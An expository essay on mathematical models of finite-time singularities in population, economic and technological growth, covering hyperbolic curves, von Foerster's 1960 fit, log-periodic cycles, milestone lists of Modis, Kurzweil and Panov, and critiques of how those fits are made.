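# Finite-time singularity models of technological growth, and what happens when cycles are added to them

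## Exponential growth, hyperbolic growth and the date at which a curve becomes infinite

A finite-time singularity is a date at which the quantity in a mathematical model, or only its growth rate, becomes infinite. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) showed that population and economic output grew faster than exponentially for most of known history. In such growth the percentage growth rate keeps rising, and some of the simplest curves that describe it become infinite at a definite time. The best-known example dates from 1960, when the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to about two thousand years of population estimates and found that it became infinite in late 2026. Other researchers have since fitted similar curves to economic output and stock indices, and some have added cycles because real growth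 comes in surges.

### Four curves and their doubling times

Doubling times are the easiest way to tell growth curves apart. An exponential quantity grows by a fixed percentage, dx/dt = r·x, so it doubles every 0.69/r years, whatever its size. At 2 per cent a year, that is 35 years. A logistic curve starts out nearly exponential and then levels off at a ceiling. For a population, the ceiling is the carrying capacity, the largest number the environment can support with the technology of the time. In double-exponential growth, the percentage rate grows exponentially. In hyperbolic growth, x = C/(t_c − t), the percentage rate rises in proportion to x, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

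The table gives successive doubling times, in years, for curves whose first doubling takes a century. The logistic curve starts at a twentieth of its ceiling. The double-exponential curve, a case from Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity*, is exp(e^t − 1) with time rescaled.

| Curve | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | All later doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
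| Logistic | 100 | 109 | 131 | 240 | never | none |
| Exponential | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | endless |
| Double-exponential | 100 | 65 | 48 | 39 | 32 | endless |
| Hyperbolic | 100 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 6.25 | 6.25 |

Only the hyperbola reaches infinity in a finite time. Double-exponential doubling times also shrink, but the hundredth doubling takes roughly a hundredth of some fixed time and the thousandth roughly a thousandth, and the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite sum. Each hyperbolic doubling takes half as long as the one before, which gives the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, and this adds up to 2. Infinitely many hyperbolic doublings therefore fit into a finite time, which Ide and Sornette call the essence of the matter in *Oscillatory Finite-Time Singularities in Finance, Population and Rupture*.

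In a simple example from Slate Star Codex's *1960*, a population of 100 million in AD 1 takes a thousand years to double, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The population reaches 200 million in 1000, 400 million in 1500, 800 million in 1750 and 1.6 billion in 1875, and becomes infinite by 2000. Actual growth has been less regular. *News just in* (Hart, 2026) puts world population at 1 billion in 1805, 2 billion in 1926, 4 billion in 1974 and 8 billion in 2022, so the doublings took 121, 48 and 48 years.

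A small change to the growth equation can turn a double-exponential curve into a singular one. The double-exponential curve in the table solves dx/dt = (1 + ln x)·x. Sandberg squares the logarithm, and the solution becomes exp(tan t), which is infinite at t = π/2. The two kinds of growth are hard to tell apart in a noisy record that covers only a few doublings.

### Solving the growth equation

The basic equation of the subject is

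dx/dt = a·x^(1+δ).

Here a is a constant, and the feedback exponent δ measures how strongly a larger x raises its own percentage growth rate, which is a·x^δ. With δ = 0 the growth is exponential. For δ above zero, move everything that contains x to one side:

x^−(1+δ) dx = a dt.

Integrating from a starting value x₀ at time t₀ gives

x₀^−δ − x^−δ = a·δ·(t − t₀).

So x^−δ falls in a straight line as time passes. When it hits zero, x is infinite, and that happens at the critical time

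t_c = t₀ + 1/(a·δ·x₀^δ).

If τ = t_c − t is the time left, the solution is x = (a·δ·τ)^(−1/δ), or x ∝ τ^z with trend exponent z = −1/δ. For δ = 1 this is the hyperbola x = C/τ, with C = 1/a. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, plots 1/x against time because this turns a hyperbola into a straight line that reaches zero at t_c.

The model also gives a growth rate and a doubling time, which are useful for checking fits. The relative growth rate at any moment is 1/(δτ), and the next doubling takes (1 − 2^−δ)·τ years, which is τ/2 for a hyperbola.

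The date of the singularity depends on the starting value, so mathematicians call the singularity "movable". Golosovsky's *Hyperbolic Growth of the Human Population of the Earth* uses C = 1.8×10^11 person-years for world population. With that constant, a population of 3 billion is 60 years from the singularity, and a population of 1.5 billion is 120 years from it.

Johansen and Sornette point out that any positive δ produces a singularity in finite time. The smaller δ is, the later the singularity comes. If x is now growing at 2 per cent a year, the time left is 1/(0.02·δ) years, which is 50 years for δ = 1, 500 years for δ = 0.1 and 5,000 years for δ = 0.01. A fit that cannot distinguish δ from zero therefore puts no upper limit on t_c.

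Ide and Sornette write the equation as dp/dt = p^m, with m = 1 + δ, and give the critical time as (m − 1)/p(0)^(m−1). The factor m − 1 should be in the denominator, so the printed formula is correct only for m = 2, the hyperbolic case.

The singularity also survives the addition of an ordinary exponential term. Take

dx/dt = (x/T)·(1 + x/B),

which is the logistic equation with its minus sign turned into a plus. Growth is nearly exponential while x is far below B and nearly hyperbolic once x is far above it. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) gives the solution, which becomes infinite at t_c = t₀ + T·ln(1 + B/x₀). Yakovenko fitted this curve to world population from 1700 to 2000 and got T = 593 years and B = 443 million. Starting from his figure of 580 million people in 1693, the time left is 593·ln(1 + 443/580), or about 337 years. That lands on 2030, the singularity date of his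 fit.

### Infinite size, infinite speed and the "technological singularity"

In all of these solutions x itself becomes infinite, but a curve can also become infinitely steep at a finite height. One example is x = A − B·√τ, where A and B are now positive constants. As τ falls to zero, x rises to A, while its slope, B/(2√τ), grows without limit. Johansen and Sornette give the example p = exp(t·p). At t_c = 1/e ≈ 0.368, its solution has reached only e ≈ 2.72, but its growth rate is infinite.

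When the feedback acts on the speed of growth, x can stay finite at t_c even though its speed becomes infinite. Let v = dx/dt obey dv/dt = v^m, so that v ∝ τ^(−1/(m−1)), where τ is the time left before t_c. The rise in x is the integral of v over time, which is finite when m is above 2. Ide and Sornette find the same threshold in a fuller model that also oscillates. Stronger feedback keeps x finite because nearly all of the increase in v comes just before t_c, which leaves x too little time to grow without limit. A fit with m above 2 therefore gives forecasters a finite value for x at t_c.

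Neither kind of infinity is what most people mean by a "technological singularity". Sandberg collects nine meanings of that phrase:

- accelerating change
- technology that improves itself
- an "intelligence explosion", in which smarter systems make still smarter ones
- the emergence of superintelligence
- a horizon beyond which prediction fails
- a shift to new forms of organisation
- a crisis that comes from growing complexity
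- the inflexion point at which logistic growth begins to slow
- infinite progress, meaning a rate of progress that becomes infinite in finite time

Only growth that becomes infinite at a finite date is a mathematical singularity, and Sandberg doubts that many people find such growth plausible. Change can accelerate without a singularity, as in a double-exponential curve, which grows at an increasing rate but stays finite at every date.

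Some growth theorists, whom Sandberg quotes, reject any model that produces infinite knowledge in finite time. They also reject δ below zero, because knowledge would then start from nothing at a finite date in the past, so only exponential growth remains. Sandberg replies that a simplified model need not hold for ever. Theories of gravity also contain singularities, which physicists take as signs of where the theory stops applying. A growth curve can likewise fit the past and the near future but fail later, when factors outside the model take over. This is a fair defence of the curve but a weaker defence of t_c, because that date falls in the period when Sandberg expects the model to fail.

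### The equation of 1960

In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) began with the logistic model, in which crowding lowers a population's "productivity", their word for births minus deaths per head per year. They suggested that crowding might have the opposite effect on people, who can communicate and cooperate. They therefore made productivity proportional to N^(1/k), where N is the population. This is the growth equation with δ = 1/k, and its solution is N = C/τ^k.

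A literature search gave them 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, and they dropped any that looked like a copy of another. They then fitted all three constants by least squares, the method that makes the sum of the squared misses as small as possible:

- t_c = 2026.87 ± 5.50
- C = (1.79 ± 0.14)×10^11
- k = 0.990 ± 0.009

The root-mean-square miss was about 7 per cent. Since k is so close to 1, the curve is almost exactly a hyperbola.

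For a worked example, round the constants to C = 1.8×10^11, k = 1 and t_c = 2026.9. At the start of 1960, τ is 66.9 years. The curve gives a population of 1.8×10^11/66.9, or 2.69 billion, growing at 1/66.9, or 1.5 per cent a year. At a constant 1.5 per cent the next doubling would take 46 years. On the hyperbola the rate keeps rising, so it takes half of τ, about 33 years, and the curve passes 5.4 billion in 1993. It passes 10.8 billion in 2010 and 21.5 billion in 2018. (The actual population in November 2026 was a little over 8 billion.)

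The unrounded constants give a population of 2.79 billion for 1960. The true number was roughly 3 billion, so the curve was 7 to 10 per cent too low at the end of its data, which is about the usual error for this fit. Von Foerster and colleagues print the doubling time as 0.445·τ, but their formula gives 0.503·τ with k = 0.990.

The error range, from May 2021 to May 2032, covers only the scatter of the estimates around a curve of this shape. It does not allow for growth departing from that curve. By the paper's playful estimate, Charlemagne could have dated doomsday to within 300 years from the evidence of his time, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

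The exact day was a joke. The decimal .87 falls in mid-November, and the paper names the 13th because it was von Foerster's birthday, according to the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, quoted by Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. In 2026 it was also a Friday. Time magazine reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not really believe the population would become infinite and was using the equation to draw attention to the trouble that accelerating growth would bring.

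### Cycles, and time measured as a logarithm

Three numbers describe a simple cycle. The period P is the time from one peak to the next, the amplitude is the size of the swing, and the phase says where in the cycle the clock starts. One way to add a cycle to a growth trend is to multiply:

x(t) = trend(t) × [1 + ε·cos(Ωt + φ)], with Ω = 2π/P.

With a period of 50 years, Ω is 0.126 radians a year. If the relative amplitude ε is 0.1, x swings between 10 per cent above the trend and 10 per cent below it. Changing the phase φ moves all the peaks earlier or later together.

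A cycle of fixed length becomes harder to see against hyperbolic growth as t_c approaches. Between 500 and 450 years before t_c, the trend grows by 11 per cent, so a 10 per cent swing from a 50-year cycle is conspicuous. In the last 50 years before t_c, the trend doubles infinitely many times within a single cycle.

Measuring time as ln τ removes the mismatch. Taking logarithms of x = C·τ^z gives ln x = ln C + z·ln τ, so the trend becomes a straight line and t_c lies infinitely far along the axis. A log-periodic cycle is one that is regular in ln τ, with the form cos(ω·ln τ + φ). Each cycle lowers ln τ by 2π/ω, which divides τ by the scaling ratio λ = exp(2π/ω). Johansen and Sornette's best fit to world population has ω ≈ 6.3, so λ is about 2.7. If one peak comes 200 years before t_c, the next ones come 74, 27 and 10 years before it, and infinitely many more follow in the final decade. A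 hyperbolic trend grows by the same factor of 2.7 in each cycle.

Ide and Sornette describe the same thing as a symmetry. A plain power law keeps its shape, apart from a multiplier, when τ shrinks by any factor. If a log-periodic cycle is added, this holds only when the factor is λ or a whole-number power of λ.

A practical drawback of the logarithmic clock is that using it requires first choosing the critical time, t_c. The years 1900 and 1980 are 0.96 apart in ln τ if the singularity falls in 2030, and 0.76 apart if it falls in 2050. The choice of t_c can therefore affect whether peaks look evenly spaced.

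## Choosing a record of technological growth

Unlike population, technology has no natural unit, so anyone who fits a growth curve to it must first decide what to count, and that choice can determine the shape of the curve. Sandberg cites Rescher's law, which holds that the number of first-rate scientific findings grows only with the logarithm of research spending, while the number of lesser findings may grow in proportion to spending. If spending grows exponentially, first-rate findings therefore increase linearly, while lesser ones may increase exponentially. The choice of measure also matters in computing, where Modis (2006), in *The Singularity Myth*, objects that the inventor Ray Kurzweil finds double-exponential growth only when he divides computing speed by price.

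### The available records

World population is the usual proxy for technology, on the reasoning that better tools feed more people. The economist Michael Kremer traced the hyperbolic growth of population back a million years. Sandberg thinks population may be less biased than lists of great events. But population tracks technology only indirectly, and biology limits how fast it can grow. An invention that makes people richer without adding births does not show up in population figures.

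Economic output is closer to what most people mean by technological growth. But nobody measured income for most of history, so early output figures are largely population estimates multiplied by guesses at income per head. The shape of the curve is also disputed. According to Sandberg, the economist Robin Hanson found that three successive exponential eras, with doubling times of 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years, fit two million years of output better than a hyperbola does.

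The performance of a single technology has a well-defined unit, such as transistors per chip, and often yearly measurements. Computing trends are the best-known case. But such records rarely last more than a few decades, and each technology tends to level off. Sandberg describes work by François Meyer and Jacques Vallee, who found faster-than-exponential growth in power, speed and typesetting. Their long curves were chains of smaller logistic curves, one for each technology.

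The longest records are lists of milestones or of stages in the history of production. They give only dates and contain no measured quantity.

| Record | Span | Points | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| World population | thousands of years, or a million with rough estimates | 24 in the fit of 1960 | guesswork in early figures; limits on births |
| World output | up to 2 million years | few early ones that are independent of population | guessed income per head |
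| One technology | usually decades | often one a year | choice of unit; levelling-off |
| Milestones | up to the age of the universe | usually 20 to 30 | choice and dating of events |
| Stages of production | 40,000 years | 20 | choice of events, and a theory that fixes the number of stages |

### The lists of Modis, Kurzweil and Panov

In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) gathered 302 dates from 13 lists of turning points since the Big Bang. His sources included Encyclopaedia Britannica, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar", which compresses the history of the universe into one year. The biochemist Paul Boyer sent a list without dates, and Modis supplied the dates. Modis wrote the thirteenth list himself, partly because the others neglected the twentieth century.

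He then sorted the dates into bins that widen logarithmically into the past, chosen so that each bin contained one cluster. He took the peak of each cluster as a "canonical" milestone, which gave 28 in all. Some milestones combine quite different events. The one at 54.6 million years ago covers both the first primates and the asteroid impact that ended the dinosaurs, although the museum's own list dates the impact to 65 million years ago.

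To get from dates to a rate, Modis defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. If all milestones are equally important, the added complexity is proportional to one over the gap:

rate = 1/(t_(n+1) − t_n).

For example, his list puts the industrial revolution 225 years before 2000 and modern physics 100 years before. The gap is 125 years, so the rate is 0.008 milestones a year.

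Kurzweil used these data in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He plotted the time to the next event against the time before the present, both on logarithmic scales, and the points fell close to a straight line. He also reprinted the canonical list without the Big Bang, which leaves 27 milestones from the origin of the Milky Way to the Internet.

The Russian physicist Alexander Panov presented a separate list in 2003. It has 20 "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life 4 billion years ago to the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. Panov described their dates by

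t_n = t_c − T/α^n,

where T is 4 billion years and α is the ratio between the lengths of successive phases. He found α = 2.67, so a typical phase lasts a little over a third as long as the one before. As with the doublings of a hyperbola, infinitely many such phases fit into a finite time, and by Panov's calculation that time ran out in 2004. He noticed that 2.67 is close to the mathematical constant e, about 2.718, but left open whether this means anything.

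### Korotayev's fits

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted both lists with a power law,

rate = C/(t_c − t)^β,

and chose t_c by least squares. A later version of the paper, *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, gives these results:

| List | C | β | t_c | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modis–Kurzweil | 2.054 | 1.003 | 2029 | 0.9989 |
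| Panov | 1.886 | 1.01 | 2027 | 0.9991 |

R² is the share of the variation in the data that the curve accounts for. Since β is nearly 1, both curves are almost exact hyperbolas. For the industrial revolution, in 1775, τ is 254 years and the first curve gives 2.054/254, or 0.0081 milestones a year, compared with 0.0080 in the list.

Korotayev criticises Kurzweil for calling this growth exponential, since an exponential has no singularity. Some of the confusion comes from the choice of horizontal axis. Modis fitted an exponential as a function of milestone number rather than date. In that fit, the gaps after the 1995 Internet milestone are 13.4, 6.3, 3.0 and 1.4 years, and the total, including all later gaps, is only about 25 years. An exponential in milestone number is therefore a hyperbola in calendar time, here with a singularity around 2020.

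The constant C also depends on where in each gap the rate is assigned. Korotayev assigns it to the beginning, and he notes that assigning it to the middle brings C closer to 1 with the same list. The method also affects the date of the singularity, which Panov put in 2004 and Korotayev puts in 2027 from the same events.

### A series of production phases

In *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity*, Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev (2022) tried to replace a loose list of events with a theory of stages. They divide the past 40,000 years into four "production principles": hunter-gatherer, craft-agrarian, trade-industrial and scientific-cybernetic. Each has six phases, which run from the first appearance of a new way of producing things, through its spread and dominance, to the preparation of the next. The three completed principles lasted 30,000, 9,400 and 525 years, and the first phase took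 up about 30 per cent of each.

The start of a phase counts as one technological transition, and the rate is again one over the gap. The 20 phases that have begun so far, the last of them in 1995, supply 19 rates. Grinin and colleagues fitted them with

rate = 1.55/(2018 − t)^0.9,

with an R² of 0.98. Rates do not rise smoothly in this series. They fall when a new principle opens with a long first phase, for instance from 0.038 a year in 1929–1955 to 0.025 in 1955–1995.

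The paper then simplifies the formula to 1.55/(2018 − t) because the exponent, 0.9, is close to 1. The exponent is worth keeping, though. For 1830, the full formula gives 0.0139 transitions a year and the simplified one gives 0.0082, while the series has one transition in 60 years, or 0.0167 a year.

Grinin and colleagues prefer another fit, which includes phases they predict will begin in 2030, 2055, 2070 and 2080. They base these dates on the proportions of earlier principles. Adding the four predicted rates changes the curve to 3.32/(2106 − t)^0.98, which moves the critical time by 88 years but leaves R² at 0.98.

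### The recency objection

People remember recent events in more detail than distant ones, and this alone could produce the acceleration. Suppose a compiler working in year P picks events so that each is q times closer to P than the one before. The gap after an event at time t is then (P − t)·(1 − 1/q), and the rate is

1/gap = [q/(q − 1)]/(P − t).

Events spaced evenly in the logarithm of time before the present give an exact hyperbola with β = 1, which becomes infinite in the year the list was compiled. If each event is half as far from the present as the one before, the ratio q is 2 and C is also 2, close to the 2.05 and 1.89 in Korotayev's fits. Such a list would therefore give nearly the same formula as his whether or not history had accelerated.

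In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber raised this objection against his own list, which arranged 40,000 years of history into intervals that halve until they converge around 2040. He warned readers that he was born in 1963 and would like to live to see that date. He suggested that a historian in 1525 could have made a similar list from Western printing in 1444, the European discovery of America 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that. Those intervals converge in 1540. Schmidhuber thought the pattern might arise because individuals and history books give equal amounts of memory to exponentially longer stretches of the past.

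Kurzweil's chart makes the problem easy to see, because its horizontal axis counts years before the present. In Washington Monthly's *the singularity* (2005), Kevin Drum extended the line to the present and concluded that the singularity should already be imminent, not 40 years away. Kurzweil answered that extending a plot with two logarithmic axes is not valid. Kevin Kelly took up Drum's chart in The Technium, an online book in progress, and argued that on such axes the singularity always appears to be about now. Kurzweil's *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006) replied that by "singularity" he means a horizon that is hard to see past, like the edge of a black hole, and not a point of infinity. This clarifies his use of the word, but doesn't explain why the points on the chart fall along a line.

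Modis gives a better answer in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He grants that the objection is partly true but argues that a handful of supremely important milestones should survive forgetting. He adds that his forecasts depend mostly on the six most recent ones, which cover too short a period for anyone to have forgotten an event of that rank. This addresses forgotten events, but not how finely a compiler divides the recent past. For example, someone in 2000 may count modern physics, the transistor and the Internet as three milestones, while someone in the year 4000 may count them as one.

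Fitting t_c, as Korotayev does, is an improvement on fixing it at the present. But only the latest gaps can locate it. Moving t_c by 30 years changes τ by less than 1 per cent for the invention of writing, and hardly at all for the dinosaurs. In the Modis–Kurzweil fit, each gap on its own implies a critical time of roughly t + 2.05 × gap:

| From | To | Gap (years) | Implied t_c |
|---|---|---|---|
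| Industrial revolution, 1775 | Modern physics, 1900 | 125 | 2032 |
| Modern physics, 1900 | DNA, transistor and nuclear energy, 1950 | 50 | 2003 |
| DNA, transistor and nuclear energy, 1950 | Internet, 1995 | 45 | 2042 |

The date of 2029 is a compromise between a few numbers like these, and it would have been different if Modis had left out the Internet or added the Moon landing.

The best test would be to compare lists compiled in different centuries. If the acceleration is real, a list compiled in 1900 should also give a singularity date near 2029. If it only reflects better memory of recent events, that list should give a date near 1900. The only early case Korotayev mentions is the historian Henry Adams, who made two calculations in 1909. One gave 1921, which fits the recency objection, and the other gave 2025.

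### How independent are the lists?

Korotayev says he began to take the lists seriously when two of them gave almost the same formula. Modis, working in Geneva, and Panov, working in Moscow, had compiled them without knowing of each other's list and with no source in common. Of Panov's 30 references, 18 were Russian works and 9 were translations into Russian. Only one event, the origin of life, has roughly the same name and date in both lists. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov has seven, and few of them match.

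That is good evidence that nobody copied, but the lists differ most in the deep past, which has almost no effect on t_c. Each of Panov's nine revolutions from the past 40,000 years has a rough counterpart in Modis's list: cave art, farming, cities and writing, the age of the Greek philosophers and the Buddha, the fall of Rome, the Renaissance, industrialisation, the years around 1950, and the 1990s. These are the standard chapters of a world history textbook. Both men also compiled their lists within a few years of 2000. If the recency objection is right, two such lists should agree on β and t_c, so their agreement is not evidence against it.

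Modis wrote that two of the lists in his collection were not independent, because he had added dates to Boyer's and the other lists had influenced his own. Another list was a biology professor's class assignment from the Internet. Kurzweil claimed 15 independent sources, but 14 came from Modis's articles and the last was the average of 13 of the others. Modis's milestones for the past century, which do the most to determine t_c, are each based on a single entry.

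Only Sagan's calendar covers the whole period with its own dates, and its last 4,800 years show no acceleration. The entries in that stretch are about 480 years apart because one second of the calendar represents roughly that long. Modis suspected that Sagan was simply listing what happened in each second, and a list's format can evidently hide an acceleration as well as create one.

The series by Grinin and colleagues is not a fully independent case. Korotayev co-wrote the paper, which uses Panov's method and matches most of Panov's recent revolutions to its own phases.

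World population is stronger evidence than the two lists because it doesn't depend on which events people remember as great. The 1960 fit to population gave nearly the same exponent and date as the lists, using data that ended about 40 years earlier. Korotayev also finds a correlation of 0.997 between population and the rate of events in Panov's list, which is consistent with the idea that more people produce more inventions. But any two hyperbolas with nearly the same t_c rise almost in proportion, so the correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. Korotayev attributes the matching dates largely to coincidence and expects growth to slow near t_c rather than become infinite.

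Sandberg mentions two other compilers, Gerald Hawkins, whose five "mindsteps" converge on 2053, and Robert Aunger, who found shrinking gaps between transitions but a plateau in the last century. Lists of economic crises give another date.

### Why a high R² is weak evidence

The Modis–Kurzweil rates differ from Korotayev's curve by about 20 per cent on average, even though the fit has an R² of 0.9989. That is nearly three times the typical error in the population fit of 1960. For example, the gap between the first mammals and the first flowering plants is 71 million years in the list but 108 million on the curve. Such errors barely lower R² because it compares them with the full range of the data, which runs from one milestone in 6 billion years to one in 45 years, a factor of about 130 million.

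Even 27 dates chosen at random on a logarithmic scale from 10 billion years ago to a few decades ago give rates that follow 1/τ with an R² of about 0.96. Choosing one random date from each of 27 equal logarithmic bins raises R² to about 0.99, with C near 2.1. Modis's logarithmic bins, with one cluster in each, have much the same effect, and taking the peak of each cluster makes the spacing even more uniform.

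Another reason cumulative totals inflate R² is that each point includes all the earlier ones. If you toss a coin 100 times and plot the running number of heads, a straight line will typically fit with an R² of about 0.99, although no toss affects the next. A curve for the total number of inventions should therefore also be tested against the number added each year.

Modis adds that a line can correlate perfectly with data and still be a poor fit, since correlation ignores differences in level and slope. He recommends chi-square per degree of freedom, which compares the data's deviations from the curve with the expected errors. By that measure, a logistic curve in milestone number, with its midpoint around 1990 and no singularity, fitted his own list slightly better than the exponential did (confidence levels of 70 and 30 per cent). He later wrote that the uncertainties were too great to take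 either fit seriously. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* notes that the same points can fit either the first half of a logistic curve or the approach to a singularity.

Modis still prefers the logistic reading. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update*, he points out that the exponential would have put new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he sees none. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) fits a newer series, from fire to artificial intelligence, with a curve that peaks and then declines. The missing milestones are evidence against the exponential only if one accepts Modis's judgement of what counts as a milestone.

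## Deriving the trend from feedback between people, knowledge and capital

Several curves fit the noisy records about equally well, so the case for a singularity rests partly on theory. That theory has to explain why the feedback exponent δ in the growth equation, dx/dt = a·x^(1+δ), should be above zero. The usual explanation is a loop in which people produce knowledge and knowledge makes it possible to feed more people. Whether the loop leads to a singularity depends on how strongly each part responds to the others.

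### More people, more inventions

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built the best-known model of this loop from three equations. In the first, output Y depends on technology A and population L, with a fixed amount of land:

Y = A·L^α.

The exponent α is below 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. The second equation comes from Malthus. Population grows until income per head falls to a subsistence level ȳ:

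Y/L = ȳ.

The third assumes that everyone has the same chance of inventing something and that everyone can use each invention. The percentage growth rate of technology is then proportional to population, with g as the research productivity of one person:

(dA/dt)/A = g·L.

The first two equations give A = ȳ·L^(1−α), so 1 per cent more technology supports 1/(1−α) per cent more people. Combining this with the third gives

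dL/dt = [g/(1−α)]·L²,

which is the growth equation with δ = 1, a hyperbola. (Johansen and Sornette write output as a power of A·L, which changes the constant but not the square.) Grinin, Markov and Korotayev (2014), in *Mathematical Modeling of Biological and Social Evolutionary Macrotrends*, explain the square in words. If population has risen tenfold, technology must have risen about tenfold to feed it. Ten times as many inventors are now improving a technology ten times as large, so it gains a hundred times as much each year.

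Kremer tested whether population growth rises in proportion to population. He regressed growth, in per cent a year, on population, in billions, over 37 periods from one million BC to 1990. Each extra billion people was associated with 0.524 percentage points more growth (standard error 0.026). The intercept was almost zero and R² was 0.92. If technology had advanced at a constant rate, the slope would have been zero and the intercept positive. Kremer's slope implies a hyperbola with C = 191 billion person-years, close to the 179 billion of the 1960 fit.

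Fitting growth rates is a harder test than fitting a curve to population itself, because growth rates are not running totals. Errors in the data also bias the test against the model, because an estimate that is too low makes the growth after it look too fast, which pairs small populations with high growth. But the slope is not very stable, and it doubled to 1.11 with 11 evenly spaced dates. Giving long periods more weight reduced R² to 0.62. Growth in the most recent periods had also begun to fall below the fitted line, which gives 2.3 per cent for the 1980s when the actual figure was 1.8.

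In his second test, which doesn't depend on the shape of any curve, Kremer compared societies that had no technological contact with one another. He found that those with larger initial populations had faster growth in technology and population.

### A population that lags behind its technology

Kremer's simple model lets population jump at once to whatever level technology can support. Korotayev (2005), in *A Compact Macromodel of World System Evolution*, lets it catch up gradually. With A for technology and b·A for the carrying capacity, his two equations are

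dL/dt = a·(b·A − L)·L
dA/dt = c·L·A.

Growth remains hyperbolic when the lag is included. Substituting L = C/τ and b·A = D/τ gives C = 1/c and D = 1/c + 1/a, so population stays at a constant fraction, a/(a + c), of the carrying capacity. With the constants Korotayev chose for 1650 to 1962, that fraction is 95 per cent, and the solution becomes infinite around 2025.

The lag does not undermine the result because the first equation lets the percentage growth rate of the population rise without limit as the gap between population and carrying capacity widens.

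Korotayev had to set the constant c in the second equation to 0.32 to match population from 10,000 to 500 BC, but to only 0.041 from 500 BC onwards. To explain the change, he suggests that the world's societies became much more closely connected in the first millennium BC. However, isolated societies share fewer inventions, so one would expect c to be lower in the earlier period, but it is about eight times higher.

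### Knowledge and capital with a fixed population

A singularity does not require a growing population. Johansen and Sornette adapted a standard growth model in which knowledge A and capital K (machines, buildings and equipment) build on each other. If population is constant, the equations are

dA/dt = b·A^θ·K^β
dK/dt = a·A^(1−s)·K^s.

Here θ measures how much existing knowledge helps research, and β measures how much capital helps it. The exponent s, between 0 and 1, is capital's share in producing goods. A fixed fraction of those goods goes into new capital.

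To find a singularity, try A ∝ τ^(−u) and K ∝ τ^(−v). The powers of τ on the two sides of each equation must match:

u + 1 = θ·u + β·v
v + 1 = (1−s)·u + s·v.

The second line gives u = v + 1/(1−s). Substituting this into the first gives

u = (1 + β − s) / [(1−s)(θ + β − 1)]
v = (2 − θ − s) / [(1−s)(θ + β − 1)].

Both exponents are positive only if θ + β > 1. (They also require θ < 2 − s. Above that, knowledge becomes infinite by itself and capital stays finite.)

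When θ = 1/2, β = 1 and s = 1/2, holding capital constant gives dA/dt ∝ A^(1/2), so knowledge grows only as the square of time. Capital also grows as the square of time if knowledge is held constant. When both can grow, u = 6 and v = 4, so both become infinite at the same t_c. Doubling knowledge and capital together doubles the output of new capital, so capital roughly keeps pace with knowledge. Growth in both then speeds up research, making its effective exponent close to θ + β instead of θ.

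Johansen and Sornette also let population grow, in proportion to capital, with γ as the response of research to the number of researchers. The threshold then disappears, and any positive β + γ gives a singularity, again if θ < 2 − s. (The exponent they print for population, (2 − θ − s)/(β + γ), should also be divided by 1 − s.) Every variable becomes infinite on the same date, and they use this to explain the similar critical times they found for population and stock indices. But many kinds of link between the variables would produce a shared date, so the similar times do not show that this one is correct.

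### Between exponential and singular growth

When dx/dt is a power of x, any exponent above 1 produces a singularity. For other functions, the boundary between growth with and without a singularity is less obvious. If dx/dt = f(x), the time x takes to become infinite is the integral of 1/f(x) from the starting value to infinity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses this as the general test, under which a singularity exists if the integral is finite and f stays positive.

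The growth law dx/dt = x·ln x produces a double-exponential curve, but squaring the logarithm produces a finite-time singularity. With u = ln x, the original law becomes du/dt = u, so u grows exponentially, while the squared version becomes du/dt = u², so u grows hyperbolically. Sandberg notes that any power of the logarithm above 1 gives a singularity. In the table, x starts at 10 and initially grows at 2 per cent a year under every law.

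| dx/dt proportional to | Years to reach 1 million | Years to infinity |
|---|---|---|
| x | 576 | never |
| x^1.1 | 342 | 500 |
| x·ln x | 206 | never |
| x·(ln x)^1.1 | 189 | 1,151 |
| x·(ln x)² | 96 | 115 |
| x² | 50 | 50 |

The third and fourth laws take 206 and 189 years to reach a million. That difference would be hard to see in historical data, yet only one of the two laws has a singularity. A law with a singularity can also grow more slowly for centuries than one without, as x^1.1 does compared with x·ln x.

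Kurzweil prefers the double exponential and gives three reasons in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book. He finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. He also thinks the data fit a double exponential, since computing power per dollar doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by its end. His third reason is a network effect. Doubling the size of the Internet makes it more valuable to each user, but not twice as valuable, so he takes the value to each of n users as ln n and the total as n·ln n.

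The first reason is based on limits, which his own equation also leaves out. The second cannot distinguish between neighbouring rows of the table. The third is a real mechanism, but it works only if the exponent on the logarithm is exactly 1.

In another derivation of the double exponential, Kurzweil assumes that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to both itself and the resources spent on computing, and that those resources grow exponentially. Sandberg asks why resources should grow at a fixed rate, since better technology presumably makes the economy grow faster. If resources rose with even a small power of knowledge, the model would again produce a singularity.

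### "Infinite knowledge in finite time"

The growth theorists who call this impossible would reject every law in the table with a date in its last column, and Sandberg describes economists who changed their equations to rule out such growth. Sandberg replies that a model need not hold for ever, and Ord adds that a hyperbola may hold over an enormous range of x even if it fails before t_c. In the last row of the table, x passes a million about four hours before t_c, so a ceiling at a million would prevent x from reaching infinity but leave nearly all of the curve intact.

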